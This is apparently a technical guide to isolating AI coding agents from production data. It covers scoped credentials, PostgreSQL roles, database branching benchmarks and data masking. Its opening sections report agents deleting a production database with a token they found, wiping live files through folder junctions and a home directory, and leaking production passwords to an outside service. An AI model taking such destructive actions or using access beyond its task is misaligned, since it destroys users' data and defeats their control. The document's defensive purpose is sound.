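4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
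5. The volume contained the production database and its backups, and both disappeared.

The deletion took nine seconds. This case is better supported than the other two because the two sides agree on the main facts despite their open dispute. In Railway's public response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same deletion request and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The agent's reasons are less certain. Its written "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging is no better as evidence than the one from Replit's agent.

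Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. When people arrived to collect rental cars that Saturday, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) and other early reports, which describe three months of data as apparently lost, are out of date. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

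According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. PocketOS was lucky that the disaster backups existed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS's founder whether anyone could recover the data.

The founder and the hosting company disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The following table applies the limits he lists to an agent in the same position:

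| What the token covers | Could an agent working on staging use it to delete production? |
|---|---|
| The whole account, as at PocketOS | Yes |
| One workspace, which can contain several projects | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| One project | Yes, if the project includes production |
| Only the staging environment of one project | No |

These limits on where a token works may not have been enough at PocketOS, because a token that manages a live service's domains presumably needs some access to production. Crane therefore also asks for limits on what a token can do, so that a token made for managing domains cannot delete a disk. Railway offers such detailed permissions through OAuth, which lets users grant selected rights to outside applications. If a provider doesn't offer similar permissions for ordinary tokens, the domain token should not be on a machine where an agent works.

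While PocketOS was running on the old backup, its newest clients had no accounts in its database, but the payment service Stripe kept billing them.

Even if a development copy has its own address, password and disk, the application using it can still contact outside services. If the booking service's agent merges duplicate accounts on a copy that contains real email addresses, the application may email every affected customer, and the team can't take back those emails by deleting the copy.

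Teams usually replace each outside service with a harmless substitute. The development environment can send its mail to a program that stores messages without delivering them, and use the payment provider's test keys, which move no money. The team also has to check the copied database for scheduled jobs that contact other systems and stored passwords for other databases, because these can still work in the copy.

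### Links that lead out of the copy

An agent can also damage live data while working only on what appears to be a copy. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-option prices. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. The last required replacing an old test copy with a new one, so the agent first cleared out the old one.

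The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to a different folder on the same computer, in this case to the live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent's deletion script had a precaution against following symbolic links, another type of pointer between folders. The precaution didn't cover junctions, so the script followed them. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 were live.

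The script also deleted most of the local Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a repository stored beside the working files is not an independent backup. PocketOS's backups had the same weakness because they were on the volume that the agent deleted.

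This account, like the one about Supabase, comes from one user's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's earlier article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, says the agent "allegedly" deleted the files. The file counts are consistent and the explanation is technically plausible, but neither proves that the incident happened as described.

The lost data were ordinary files, but databases are stored in files too. SQLite, a database program common in small applications, keeps a whole database in one file. If a test folder contains a link to that file instead of a copy, an agent that changes the database there changes the live records. A team that copies a folder therefore has to check whether it copied the data or only a link to it.

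Names can mislead an agent in much the same way. Docker describes a November 2025 case in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and then tried to delete it. The shell treats `~` as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

The developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up temporary files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Claude tested whether the script would recognise his home directory as dangerous to delete, and the script did. But the test's cleanup step used the same variable, which held the home directory's path, and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data.

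Running the agent under a separate user account with no permission to delete the live files would have prevented all three accidents. The operating system would have refused the command whether the agent reached the files through a junction, a `~` or a badly chosen variable. Better deletion scripts would also have prevented the accidents, but each one would have needed a different script.

### Separate accounts and fewer secrets

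The same principle applies to hosting services and database servers. The booking service can keep development and production in separate hosting accounts, so that a development token can't delete a production volume even if someone forgot to restrict the token's permissions. Willison did this on a small scale when he used a separate Fly.io organisation for a single investigation. These measures are designed to guard against mistakes, but in tests during 2026 agents have also got out of environments meant to contain them.

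Separate accounts help little if the passwords for both are on the same machine. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports such a case from NordLayer, a company that sells network security. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to get one access token from a configuration file that also contained production passwords. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead.

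The assistant didn't use those passwords to change anything, as far as the report shows, and NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories. But the passwords were in the assistant's prompt while it worked, and the outside service received them too. The assistant opened the file while following the project's instructions, so the incident required no unusual behaviour. Telling it to ignore the other lines would have been weak protection, because it would have read them anyway.

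Approval prompts can create new copies of secrets. When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approved command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found this file in 103,617 public projects on GitHub. About 2% of the projects exposed sensitive secrets, 2,539 in all, including the password for a production database. Programs that scan code for secrets often missed them, because a database password inside a command can look like any other word.

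The security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It* (2026). With so many passwords stored in files, a team can't safely assume that its agent will never come across one.

Keeping production secrets off the agent's machine is more practical. The booking service can store its production password in a secrets manager, which gives passwords only to approved accounts, and approve only the deployment system. The only password in the agent's configuration file is then the development one.

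If an agent needs a token, a short lifetime limits the harm from forgotten copies. An agent that finds a one-hour token in an old file three months later can't use it. Railway now promotes a connection for agents that works roughly this way. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and the connection uses short-lived tokens that it doesn't store on disk. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user had granted access to it, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

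### A database role for the agent

Database programs have accounts of their own, which PostgreSQL calls roles. An administrator could run the following commands on the booking service's development server to create a role for the agent and confine it to one database:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_dev LOGIN PASSWORD '********'
  NOSUPERUSER NOCREATEDB NOCREATEROLE
  VALID UNTIL '2026-10-09';

CREATE DATABASE bookings_agent OWNER agent_dev;

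REVOKE CONNECT ON DATABASE bookings_agent FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE CONNECT ON DATABASE bookings_colleague FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE CONNECT ON DATABASE postgres FROM PUBLIC;
```

The first command creates a role that can log in but has no administrative powers, with a password that expires on a set date. The second creates a database that the role owns, so the agent can change or delete anything in it. The last three remove the right to connect from PUBLIC, which means all roles. They are necessary because PostgreSQL by default lets every role connect to every database on the server. Once they have run, each database is open only to its owner, administrators and roles given permission by name.

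This leaves several gaps:

- A colleague who creates another database next week will have to repeat the REVOKE command, because the default applies again to each new one.
- The expiry date prevents new logins with the old password but doesn't close connections that are already open.
- All the databases on the server share its processor and disk. An agent that fills the disk with test rows can stop a colleague's work without ever connecting to the colleague's database.
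- The role limits only connections that use its own password. An agent that finds the administrator's password can log in as the administrator.

The restrictions also interfere with some tools. According to Prisma's documentation, Prisma can create its shadow database automatically on PostgreSQL only if the role has the right to create databases, which `agent_dev` lacks. The administrator can instead create a second disposable database to serve as the shadow database and give the agent its address. The agent could still confuse the two addresses, as the agent in the Supabase case did, but both databases are disposable, so the worst result is a rebuild.

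On MySQL, an administrator can instead use a name pattern to grant the agent's account rights only on databases whose names begin with the prefix Prisma uses for its shadow databases. Such patterns are deprecated in recent versions of MySQL and stop working as patterns under one server setting, so granting rights on each database by name is safer.

### Time to undo a deletion

Delayed deletion helps when the other measures fail. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, and it also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the company will review how it presents the choice of tokens.

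A 48-hour delay is enough if somebody notices the deletion quickly, as PocketOS did, but it can be too short over a weekend. If an agent deletes a little-used volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

The delay also covers only deletions made through Railway. An agent with a database password can delete every table by sending commands to the database itself, which leaves the volume in place with an almost empty database on it. This happened to the user who lost nine months of records in May 2026, less than two weeks after Railway restored PocketOS's data. Railway's staff replied that they do not restore data after "user-initiated actions" and advised the user to turn on backups. The booking service should make its own backups and keep them in an account the agent has no credentials for.

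## How database copies are made and what they cost

Restoring a backup on a separate development server is the simplest way to give an agent its own database. But restoring a large database can take hours, and the agent needs a fresh copy whenever it ruins the last one. Faster methods let the original and the copy share data until one of them changes it. These methods differ in how long a new copy takes to create, how much disk space it uses and how fast the agent's tests run on it.

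### Full copies

PostgreSQL comes with a program, pg_dump, that reads every table and writes the contents to a file. A second server creates the tables from that file, loads the rows and rebuilds the indexes, which are sorted lists that let a database find a row without reading the whole table. Copying takes longer as the database grows. The copy is an ordinary database that shares no storage with the original, so the agent's reads and writes run at normal speed.

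PostgreSQL can also copy a database within one server. Its `CREATE DATABASE` command always copies a template, normally a nearly empty one, but an administrator can name any other database as the template. Since version 15, PostgreSQL by default copies the template block by block and records every block in the write-ahead log. PostgreSQL writes each change to this log before altering the table files, so that it can recover after a crash. An older method, FILE_COPY, copies the files directly and writes far less to the log. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE DATABASE* manual page, FILE_COPY also forces a checkpoint, in which the server writes all pending changes to disk, before and after the copy. This can slow down the server for other users.

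### File clones in PostgreSQL 18

PostgreSQL 18 can have the file system clone a database's files instead of copying them. The file system creates a second set of entries that point to the same 8 KB pages on disk. When the agent first changes a page, the file system writes the new version elsewhere and points only the agent's database to it, a technique called copy-on-write. Reads take PostgreSQL's normal path, so they are about as fast as on a full copy. On one fairly slow disk, boringSQL's *Instant database clones* measured 67 seconds for the default copy and 0.2 seconds for a clone of the same database.

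*All Your GUCs in a Row*, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, lists three conditions for this speed. The file system must support copy-on-write, as XFS and Btrfs can, but a container may, without warning, use a file system that doesn't. The administrator must request FILE_COPY explicitly, and no one can be connected to the template during the copy.

A clone also stays on the same server as its template. If the booking service cloned its production database this way, the agent's queries would compete with the live site. The service can instead load a dump into a development server each night, name it `bookings_template` and clone that for each task:

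```sql
SET file_copy_method = 'clone';

CREATE DATABASE bookings_task_17
  OWNER agent_dev
  TEMPLATE bookings_template
  STRATEGY = FILE_COPY;
```

The slow copy then happens once a night, when nobody is waiting for it. A script with administrative rights must run these commands because the `agent_dev` role cannot create databases. The same script can drop the database when the task ends.

### Copy-on-write below the database

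Xata and TigerData, which both sell hosted PostgreSQL, also share blocks, but across a cluster of storage machines. PostgreSQL uses this storage like a disk. Each branch has its own index of where its blocks are. When a user creates a branch, the service starts another PostgreSQL server and makes a new index that points to the parent's blocks. The first write to a block creates a separate copy and updates the branch's index to point to it. Reads look up the block in the index and otherwise work as usual.

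Xata describes its branches as independent PostgreSQL instances with no replication between them, so a change in one never appears in another. *BranchBench*, a Columbia University study of database branching (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), notes that the extra server makes a branch slower to create, and that small updates can force the storage to copy much larger blocks, typically 4 to 64 KB each. If the agent changes 100 bytes in each of 1,000 bookings, and every booking is in a different 64 KB block, the branch has to store about 64 MB for only 0.1 MB of new data.

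### Rebuilding pages from Neon's log

Neon, another hosted PostgreSQL service, builds its branches from the write-ahead log:

1. When a user creates a branch, Neon marks a position in the parent's log and gives the branch its own PostgreSQL server. It copies no table data.
2. When the agent first changes something, the new log entries go into the branch's own continuation of the log. The parent never sees them.
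3. When the agent reads a page that is not in memory, the branch's server requests it from Neon's storage servers. They may have to replay a series of log entries to produce the page as it should look in that branch.

Reads are fast if the page is already in memory and slower if the storage servers have to rebuild it. In an independent analysis, *Neon*, Vanlightly (2023) explains that the servers running PostgreSQL do not use local disks for this data, so the network and the storage service become the bottleneck. Neon must also keep old log entries as long as any branch depends on them.

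Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?* says a new branch takes seconds to create, whatever the size of the database. This is plausible because creating a branch involves marking a position in a log, which takes the same time for 1 GB as for 1,000 GB. Most of the wait is for the server to start.

### Dolt's tree of hashes

Dolt, a database made by DoltHub, stores tables much as Git stores code. Each table is a tree whose leaves hold rows. The nodes above the leaves identify the nodes below them by their hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents. When a row changes, so do the hashes of its leaf and all the nodes above it.

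If each node holds 200 entries, the booking service's 200,000 customers fill 1,000 leaves, with five nodes above them and one root at the top, for a total of 1,006 nodes. Dolt creates a branch by storing a new name that points to the existing root. When the agent changes one email address, Dolt writes a new leaf, a new middle node and a new root, and the branch still shares the other 1,003 nodes with the original. To read that customer's row, Dolt starts at the branch's root and follows the nodes down to the leaf.

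Dolt can also compare two branches quickly, because it can skip any part of the tree where the hashes match. The disadvantage for the booking service is that Dolt has its own storage engine. Dolt's developer also makes Doltgres, which accepts PostgreSQL commands but doesn't always carry them out the way PostgreSQL does. When a migration adds a column with a default value, PostgreSQL can usually just record the default, but Ang and colleagues found that Dolt writes it into every row. A migration's running time on Doltgres is therefore a poor guide to its running time on a PostgreSQL production database.

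### Why a transaction is not a branch

On a development database, running a migration inside a transaction is a fast and free way to check whether it works. A savepoint marks a place inside the transaction to which the agent can return without cancelling everything. But transactions have several limits as a substitute for branches:

- Other connections can't see changes that the agent hasn't committed. If the agent adds a column inside a transaction and then starts the booking application to test it, the application connects separately and doesn't find the column.
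- Going back to a savepoint discards everything after it. The agent can't keep two repairs side by side, run the tests on both and choose the better one.
- The changes disappear if the connection closes before the agent commits them.
- PostgreSQL can't clean up old versions of rows that an open transaction may still need, so a transaction that stays open while a model works will make the database grow.

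Ang and colleagues found that savepoints were enough for two of the five kinds of work in their study, both of which discard each attempt without needing it again.

### Storage and clean-up

If the booking service's database takes up 100 GB and 20 agents each need a copy, full copies take 20 × 100 = 2,000 GB. If each agent instead gets a branch and changes 0.5 GB, the branches add only 20 × 0.5 = 10 GB to the original 100 GB. The storage that branches add depends on how much the agents change, not on the size of the database.

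A migration that adds a column and fills it in for every booking rewrites the whole table, so the agent's branch may then need nearly as much space for that table as a full copy would. In BranchBench's software development workload, which includes changes like this, Neon reported 4.0 GB of extra storage, about 43 times Dolt's 93.1 MB, although Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. Ang and colleagues treat Neon's storage figures as rough, because the service starts reporting usage 15 minutes into a run and then updates it hourly.

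A branch can also take up more space even if no one uses it. Whenever the parent changes a page, the storage system has to keep the old version for the branch. If the parent changes a different 2 GB of pages every day, a branch forgotten for 30 days can require 60 GB of old pages. Twenty branches created at the same moment would share those pages, but the system would have to keep all of them even if only one forgotten branch remained.

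Deleting a branch doesn't always free its space immediately. In a test that deleted every branch after use, Dolt ended with 63.6 MB of extra data because it keeps the history of deleted branches, while Neon reported no extra data.

Hosted branches also cost money while their servers run. A comparison by Neon, which the company checked on 23 September 2026, gives a starting price of $0.01344 an hour for a branch at its competitor Supabase. Twenty such branches cost about $2 for an eight-hour day but about $194 if they run for 30 days, before storage and traffic charges. Neon automatically turns off the servers of its own idle branches, so a forgotten branch costs less.

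### How BranchBench tests these systems

BranchBench measures how well databases handle an agent that tries many alternatives. Scripts play the part of the agents, so no language model takes part. Each script repeats four steps:

1. Branch: create a new branch from an existing one and connect to it.
2. Mutate: change its schema or data.
3. Evaluate: run queries that check or score the result.
4. Prune: delete the branch, with a probability that depends on the workload.

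The five workloads differ in how many branches they use and how much work they do in each. In software development, scripts add columns and fill them in. Failure reproduction replays past transactions to find the one that caused an error. Data cleaning compares ways to repair bad records. Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of possible decisions and keeps returning to the most promising ones. Simulation runs 1,000 random futures from the same starting point.

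Ang and colleagues tested Neon, Dolt (in its Doltgres form), Xata, TigerData, PostgreSQL file clones and PostgreSQL savepoints, with a limit of two hours for each workload. Neon and Dolt did best overall:

| Workload | Branches to create | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | Completed |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | Completed | Completed |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | Completed |
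| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown number, not completed |

The paper's statement that no system could "run the workflows to completion within 2 hours" appears to refer to the full set of five, since its table marks several individual workloads as passed. *BranchBench* (Ang, Weldon and colleagues, 2026), a shorter workshop version, confirms that a tick means the system completed that workload, and that neither Neon nor Dolt completed all five.

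Some of the failures are weak evidence about the underlying design. Xata disabled the researchers' access during the tests, and undocumented request limits stopped the TigerData run. Neon allowed only 20 live branches at a time. The software development workload deletes only one branch in ten, so it would reach that limit after roughly the 25 steps that Neon completed.

### The speed figures and DoltHub's reply

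Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and up to 1,500 times slower at switching branches. Neon was expected to be slower because it has to start or contact a separate server, while Dolt only changes a pointer. The size of the difference is less certain because Ang and colleagues used Neon's hosted service over a network but ran Dolt on their own machine. They acknowledge in the workshop paper that this was not a like-for-like comparison.

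Dolt's reads, by contrast, were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's, which Ang and colleagues attribute to a tree that gets longer as branches and changes accumulate. Their smaller test doesn't fully support this explanation, because adding branches did not slow Dolt's reads when only one branch was active. When several branches were active, Dolt's total throughput stopped rising at four active branches because they all shared one server.

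DoltHub's engineers replied twice in June 2026. In DoltHub's *BranchBench* (2026), they welcomed the benchmark but wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a 4,000-fold difference, since most of their slower queries should be within a factor of two to five. DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) describes what they found and fixed:

- One query asked for about 100 neighbouring rows. Doltgres ignored the table's main index and read all 150,000 rows, which took about 1,032 milliseconds. After the repair, it took about 1.6 milliseconds, within about 5% of PostgreSQL.
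- A query that combined two tables took about 44 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in PostgreSQL. Better planning and less repeated work cut this to 4 seconds, still about 18 times slower than PostgreSQL.

DoltHub was measuring its own product, but its explanations are specific and the second result is unflattering. The explanations suggest that much of the slowness came from poor query planning, which DoltHub can fix, rather than from branching itself. They don't account for all of the slowness, since even before the repairs DoltHub found the second query only about 206 times slower than PostgreSQL, far less than 4,000 times.

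### Newer systems

By September 2026, the finding that no system could complete all five workloads was out of date. *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the University of Arizona, reran BranchBench with a two-hour limit for each system. The researchers' own system, also called Chronos, finished all five workloads, and so did PostgreSQL with one cloned database per branch on the Btrfs file system. File clones had completed only two workloads in the Columbia tests, where open connections to the template blocked the copying. The difference shows how much the setup can affect a result. Neon finished only failure reproduction, this time because of a limit of 25 branches.

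Chronos works on top of existing databases. It gives each branch a range of numbers and labels each version of a row with the range in which it is visible. In a simplified example, the main database reads at point 50, and a new branch, which owns the numbers below 50, reads at point 2. Both can see a customer's row labelled 1 to 100. If the branch changes the customer's email address, Chronos labels the new version 2 to 49 and narrows the old version's label to 50 to 100. Creating a branch therefore copies nothing, and each read needs only one extra comparison of numbers.

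This made Chronos almost 17 times faster than the Btrfs clones at tree search, although ordinary PostgreSQL without branches handled up to 1.75 times as many operations per second. A more serious drawback for the booking service is that Chronos can't yet enforce rules such as unique constraints inside the database, because a table holds several versions of the same row. The agent's task is to add such a rule, so it would need a different kind of copy to test its migration.

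*Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a database that runs in a web browser and treats a branch as a point in its log of row versions. The database is an early preview, and users must merge or delete their branches before they can save it.

### What ordinary coding work needs

Most of BranchBench's difficulty comes from workloads that few companies have yet. *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), from Columbia's DAPLab, says that a person today might create one branch to test a migration, while future agents will create thousands. It acknowledges that current production workloads don't fully stress these databases.

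The booking service's agents complete 50 tasks a day. If each task gets a branch for one hour, an average of about six branches are live during an eight-hour day, well below Neon's limit of 20. If each branch takes ten seconds to create, the agents wait a combined total of just over eight minutes a day. But if nobody deletes the branches, the company reaches the limit after just over three hours, so prompt deletion matters more to it than faster branching.

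Faster branching also saves less time than the headline ratios suggest, because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. Zhou and colleagues recorded a coding agent's tool calls in 11 workflows and replayed them on Chronos and on a combination of existing tools. Chronos ran the tool calls 5.6 times faster, but the whole job, including the model's running time, was only 1.4 times faster.

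If a company's production database runs on PostgreSQL, file clones on a development server or a hosted service such as Neon should be fast enough for ordinary coding tasks. Both let the agent test its migration on PostgreSQL itself. Dolt or Chronos becomes more attractive if agents start comparing hundreds of alternatives, but the company would then have to repeat the final test on an ordinary PostgreSQL copy.

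### Programs that remember the old database

Resetting a database doesn't reset the programs connected to it. Suppose the booking application reads the list of columns when it starts and keeps the list in memory. The agent adds a column called `merged_into`, restarts the application, sees a test fail and resets the database. The application is still running, so it continues to query `merged_into`, which no longer exists. The agent gets an error about a missing column and may try to fix code that was correct.

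Ang and colleagues give a similar example in *Agentic Data Environments*, in which a Python program keeps outdated schema information after the agent switches branches. Files can cause the same problem. *DeltaBox* (2026), a study of checkpoints for agents, notes that after a reset, a program can keep file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk.

The simplest remedy is to restart the application after every reset, which usually takes seconds. But restarting also loses the program's current state, which the agent may have spent a long time setting up. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) describes an agent that has started several servers, logged in and reproduced a bug in a browser, and now wants to try three repairs from that point. The agent needs a checkpoint that includes the files, the running programs and the terminal session as well as the database.

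Ang and colleagues built Checkpoint-lite for this. It uses copy-on-write so that a checkpoint doesn't duplicate unchanged files. It saved the file system alone in 66 milliseconds regardless of size, while a container took 11.21 seconds to save 2 GB. With 1 GB of files and program memory together, Checkpoint-lite took 1.46 seconds, while Podman, a container tool, took 8.84 seconds with an add-on that saves running programs. These are preliminary measurements by the tool's developers. According to DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), the tool is now called Waypoint and any agent can use it through a command line.

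The 66-millisecond figure covers only files, so 1.46 seconds is a better estimate of how long it takes to save a working session. Neither figure includes a database hosted elsewhere, which needs its own branch from the same point in time.

A checkpoint that saves more can still perform worse if it misses something important. DAPLab ran the same tree search on a set of terminal tasks with several checkpoint tools. Docker, which saved only the files, did about as well as starting afresh 20 times and keeping the best attempt. A version of Podman that also saved program memory did worse, partly because it was slow and lost the terminal session, which confused the agent.

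Saving everything after each step is safe, but *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds that it adds too much overhead when many agents share a machine. *Planarian* (2026) addresses one source of this overhead. After a restore, the operating system no longer has a record of which parts of a program's memory have changed, so a simple tool has to save all of the memory again at the next checkpoint.

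Commercial tools vary in what they restore. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a Replit checkpoint covers the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the connected databases. Anthropic's checkpointing feature, described in *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, tracks only files that the agent changes with its editing tools. If the agent has run a migration from the shell, rewinding restores the old code but leaves the new schema in place, and the user has to reset the database separately.

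## What data the agent's database should hold

A hosted service can create a database branch in seconds, but how useful and risky the branch is depends on the rows in it. If the customers table is empty, the agent can't see that the booking service has duplicate email addresses. It can find them in a full copy of production, but its query results then send real customers' addresses to the company that runs the model.

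A team can choose among four kinds of contents for a development database:

| Contents | Production faults it can reveal | What a leak by the agent, its model provider or its logs would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Empty schema | Misspelt names, missing tables, invalid commands | The structure of the database |
| Seed data | Also the data problems that somebody thought to include | Invented rows |
| Masked copy | Also unforeseen problems, if the masking preserves them | Anything the masking missed, and people whom an outsider can still recognise |
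| Unmasked copy | Nearly every fault that depends on the data | Everything customers have told the company |

### Empty schemas and seed data

An empty schema has production's tables, columns and rules but no rows. It is enough to catch a migration that refers to a column that no longer exists, but it can't reveal problems in the data itself.

Seed data is a small set of invented rows, so it reveals only the problems its author anticipated. Once the booking service's developers know about the duplicate accounts, they can add a pair to the seed data. But the real table may also contain addresses that differ only in capital letters. PostgreSQL normally treats Anna@example.com and anna@example.com as different text, so the new rule would accept both, and password resets could still go to the wrong account. If the agent writes both the migration and the seed rows, it can make the same oversight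 in both, which is one reason to reserve some test data that the agent never sees.

Invented records can also be impossible. Li, Grechanik and Poshyvanyk (2014), in *Sanitizing And Minimizing Databases For Software Application Test Outsourcing*, point out that real data contain relationships that the schema doesn't state. Their example is a generated record of a man who has had a hysterectomy. Nobody can judge whether a medical insurance program charges him the right amount, because nobody can say what that amount should be. Grechanik, Csallner and Fu write that tests with fake data often run less of a program's code and find fewer bugs than tests with real data.

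A database with only a handful of rows also hides problems of scale. A migration that rewrites 20 bookings finishes immediately, but the same migration might lock the production table for minutes. A script can fix this by generating millions of invented bookings.

Invented rows can leak without harming any customer. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, recommends obviously artificial names such as "FIRSTNAME1 LASTNAME2", so that nobody mistakes test records for confidential ones. It adds that test data can include extreme values that the original lacks. Seed data can therefore reveal faults that a full copy of production would miss.

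### How masking can hide the fault

Masking means replacing personal or secret values in copied data with harmless ones. A masked copy can contain oddities that nobody thought to invent. Postgres Conference's *When AI Agents Write Your Code, Who Protects Your Database?* (2026), the announcement of a talk, promises a demonstration in which an agent works on such copies and finds problems like a migration that fails on unusual production data. Whether the fault survives depends on how the masking script chooses its replacements, as four customers of the booking service show:

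| Customer | Real address | A new random address for every row | The same replacement for equal addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | anna@example.com | k7@masked.invalid | p1@masked.invalid |
| 102 | ben@example.com | r2@masked.invalid | p2@masked.invalid |
| 103 | anna@example.com | w9@masked.invalid | p1@masked.invalid |
| 104 | carla@example.com | d4@masked.invalid | p3@masked.invalid |
| **Adding the unique constraint** | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

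The third column no longer has the duplicates, so the migration succeeds on the copy and then fails on production. The agent may also conclude from the copy that no duplicates exist and write no code to handle them.

Cruder replacements give misleading results in other ways. If the script replaces every address with XXXXXX, code that merges accounts by address will merge all 200,000 customers into one. If the script sets every address to NULL instead, the unique constraint succeeds, because by default PostgreSQL doesn't treat NULLs as equal.

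Replacing identical addresses with the same substitute preserves the fault, but it also keeps customers 101 and 103 linked. Anyone who sees the copy can combine their bookings into one longer travel history, which makes the person easier to recognise. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that linked records increase the risk of re-identification (working out whom a record describes).

Replacing each address with its hash is a simple way to give equal addresses equal replacements. But an attacker with a list of email addresses can hash every one and look for matches. At a million hashes a second, a list of a billion addresses takes about 17 minutes. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Nobody can verify that a key has never leaked, so the NIST guidance advises against relying on hashing or encryption to protect direct identifiers such as names and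 email addresses.

The booking service can instead draw a random replacement for each distinct address and record the pairs in a lookup table, which it deletes when the masking script finishes. The next night's copy gets new replacements, so nobody can use the masked addresses to link the two copies, though unmasked customer numbers would still link them.

Even this method preserves only the features somebody chose to preserve. If the script gives Anna@example.com and anna@example.com unrelated replacements, the problem with capital letters disappears from the copy. If all replacements are short, the agent won't discover that a real address is too long for a new column.

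### Foreign keys and rare values

A foreign key is a column that refers to a row in another table, such as the customer number in each booking. If the masking script changes the numbers in the customers table, it must make the same changes in the bookings table, or the bookings will no longer match their customers. The schema records this connection, so a tool can follow it, but the schema may not record that support tickets contain the customer's email address as ordinary text. If the script masks those addresses differently in the tickets than in the customers table, the agent will find a customer with no tickets and may try to repair code that works.

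Related values in one row need the same care. Suppose a booking holds an arrival date, a departure date and a number of nights, and the script shifts only the arrival date. The booking would then contradict itself, and anyone could recover the real arrival date by subtracting the nights from the departure date. Garfinkel and colleagues describe the same problem with dates of hospital admission and discharge.

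Masking can also remove the differences that a program responds to. In an example from Li and colleagues, a medical program has separate code for men and women, and none of that code runs if masking replaces both "Male" and "Female" with "Human". Their method groups similar patients and creates one artificial patient for each group. In the example, it reduced nine patients to three, and the program still ran five of its six branches. On two real applications, it shrank the databases to less than a tenth of their size, and the share of program statements that the tests ran fell by at most 25%.

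K-anonymity, a popular technique, blurs the details that might identify someone until each record shares them with at least k − 1 others. Grechanik and colleagues found that it seriously reduced how much code the tests covered. Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024) raised the same concern about user-reported failures, which anonymised data may no longer trigger. They examined the effect of five privacy techniques on 19 bugs in Android applications.

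Rare values are the hardest to handle because they are useful for testing but easy to recognise. A customer may be identifiable without a name if they have 400 bookings, or if they are the only guest from a small village who asked for a wheelchair-accessible room on a particular date. NIST's guidance calls such details quasi-identifiers because they identify a person only in combination.

Grouping extreme values protects these people. One method under US health privacy rules puts everyone over 89 into a single category, "90 or older". But if the booking service cuts every history to 50 bookings, the agent can't discover that its code for merging accounts fails for a customer with 400. The team can make that failure detectable again by adding an invented customer with 400 bookings to the masked copy.

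A script that masks one column at a time can easily miss personal details in free text. A booking note may contain "call Anna's husband" and his phone number. As an example of the damage that text fields can do to an otherwise protected dataset, Garfinkel and colleagues cite a case in which Dallas police published online the names of six people who had complained of sexual assault. They avoid the word "anonymization" because no technical mechanism can ensure that nobody will ever re-identify the data. A masked copy is therefore still confidential, and a team should restrict access to it and delete it when the work is done.

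### Synthetic data

Synthetic data falls between seed data and a masked copy. A program builds a statistical model of the real table and uses it to generate new rows that don't correspond to particular customers. The rows can have realistic proportions, such as the right share of bookings in August.

The model reproduces only the patterns it has captured. If it generates each email address separately, the duplicates disappear, just as they do with random masking. But a model that captures the real data too closely can reveal that data. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) presents the balance between resemblance and privacy as the field's central problem.

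Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that people too often treat synthetic data as private just because a program generated it. Generators learn common patterns well, so ordinary customers blend in while unusual ones remain exposed. In a selection of seven commercial tools, they list only DataCebo's as offering a quantifiable guarantee of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the output can reveal about any one person's record.

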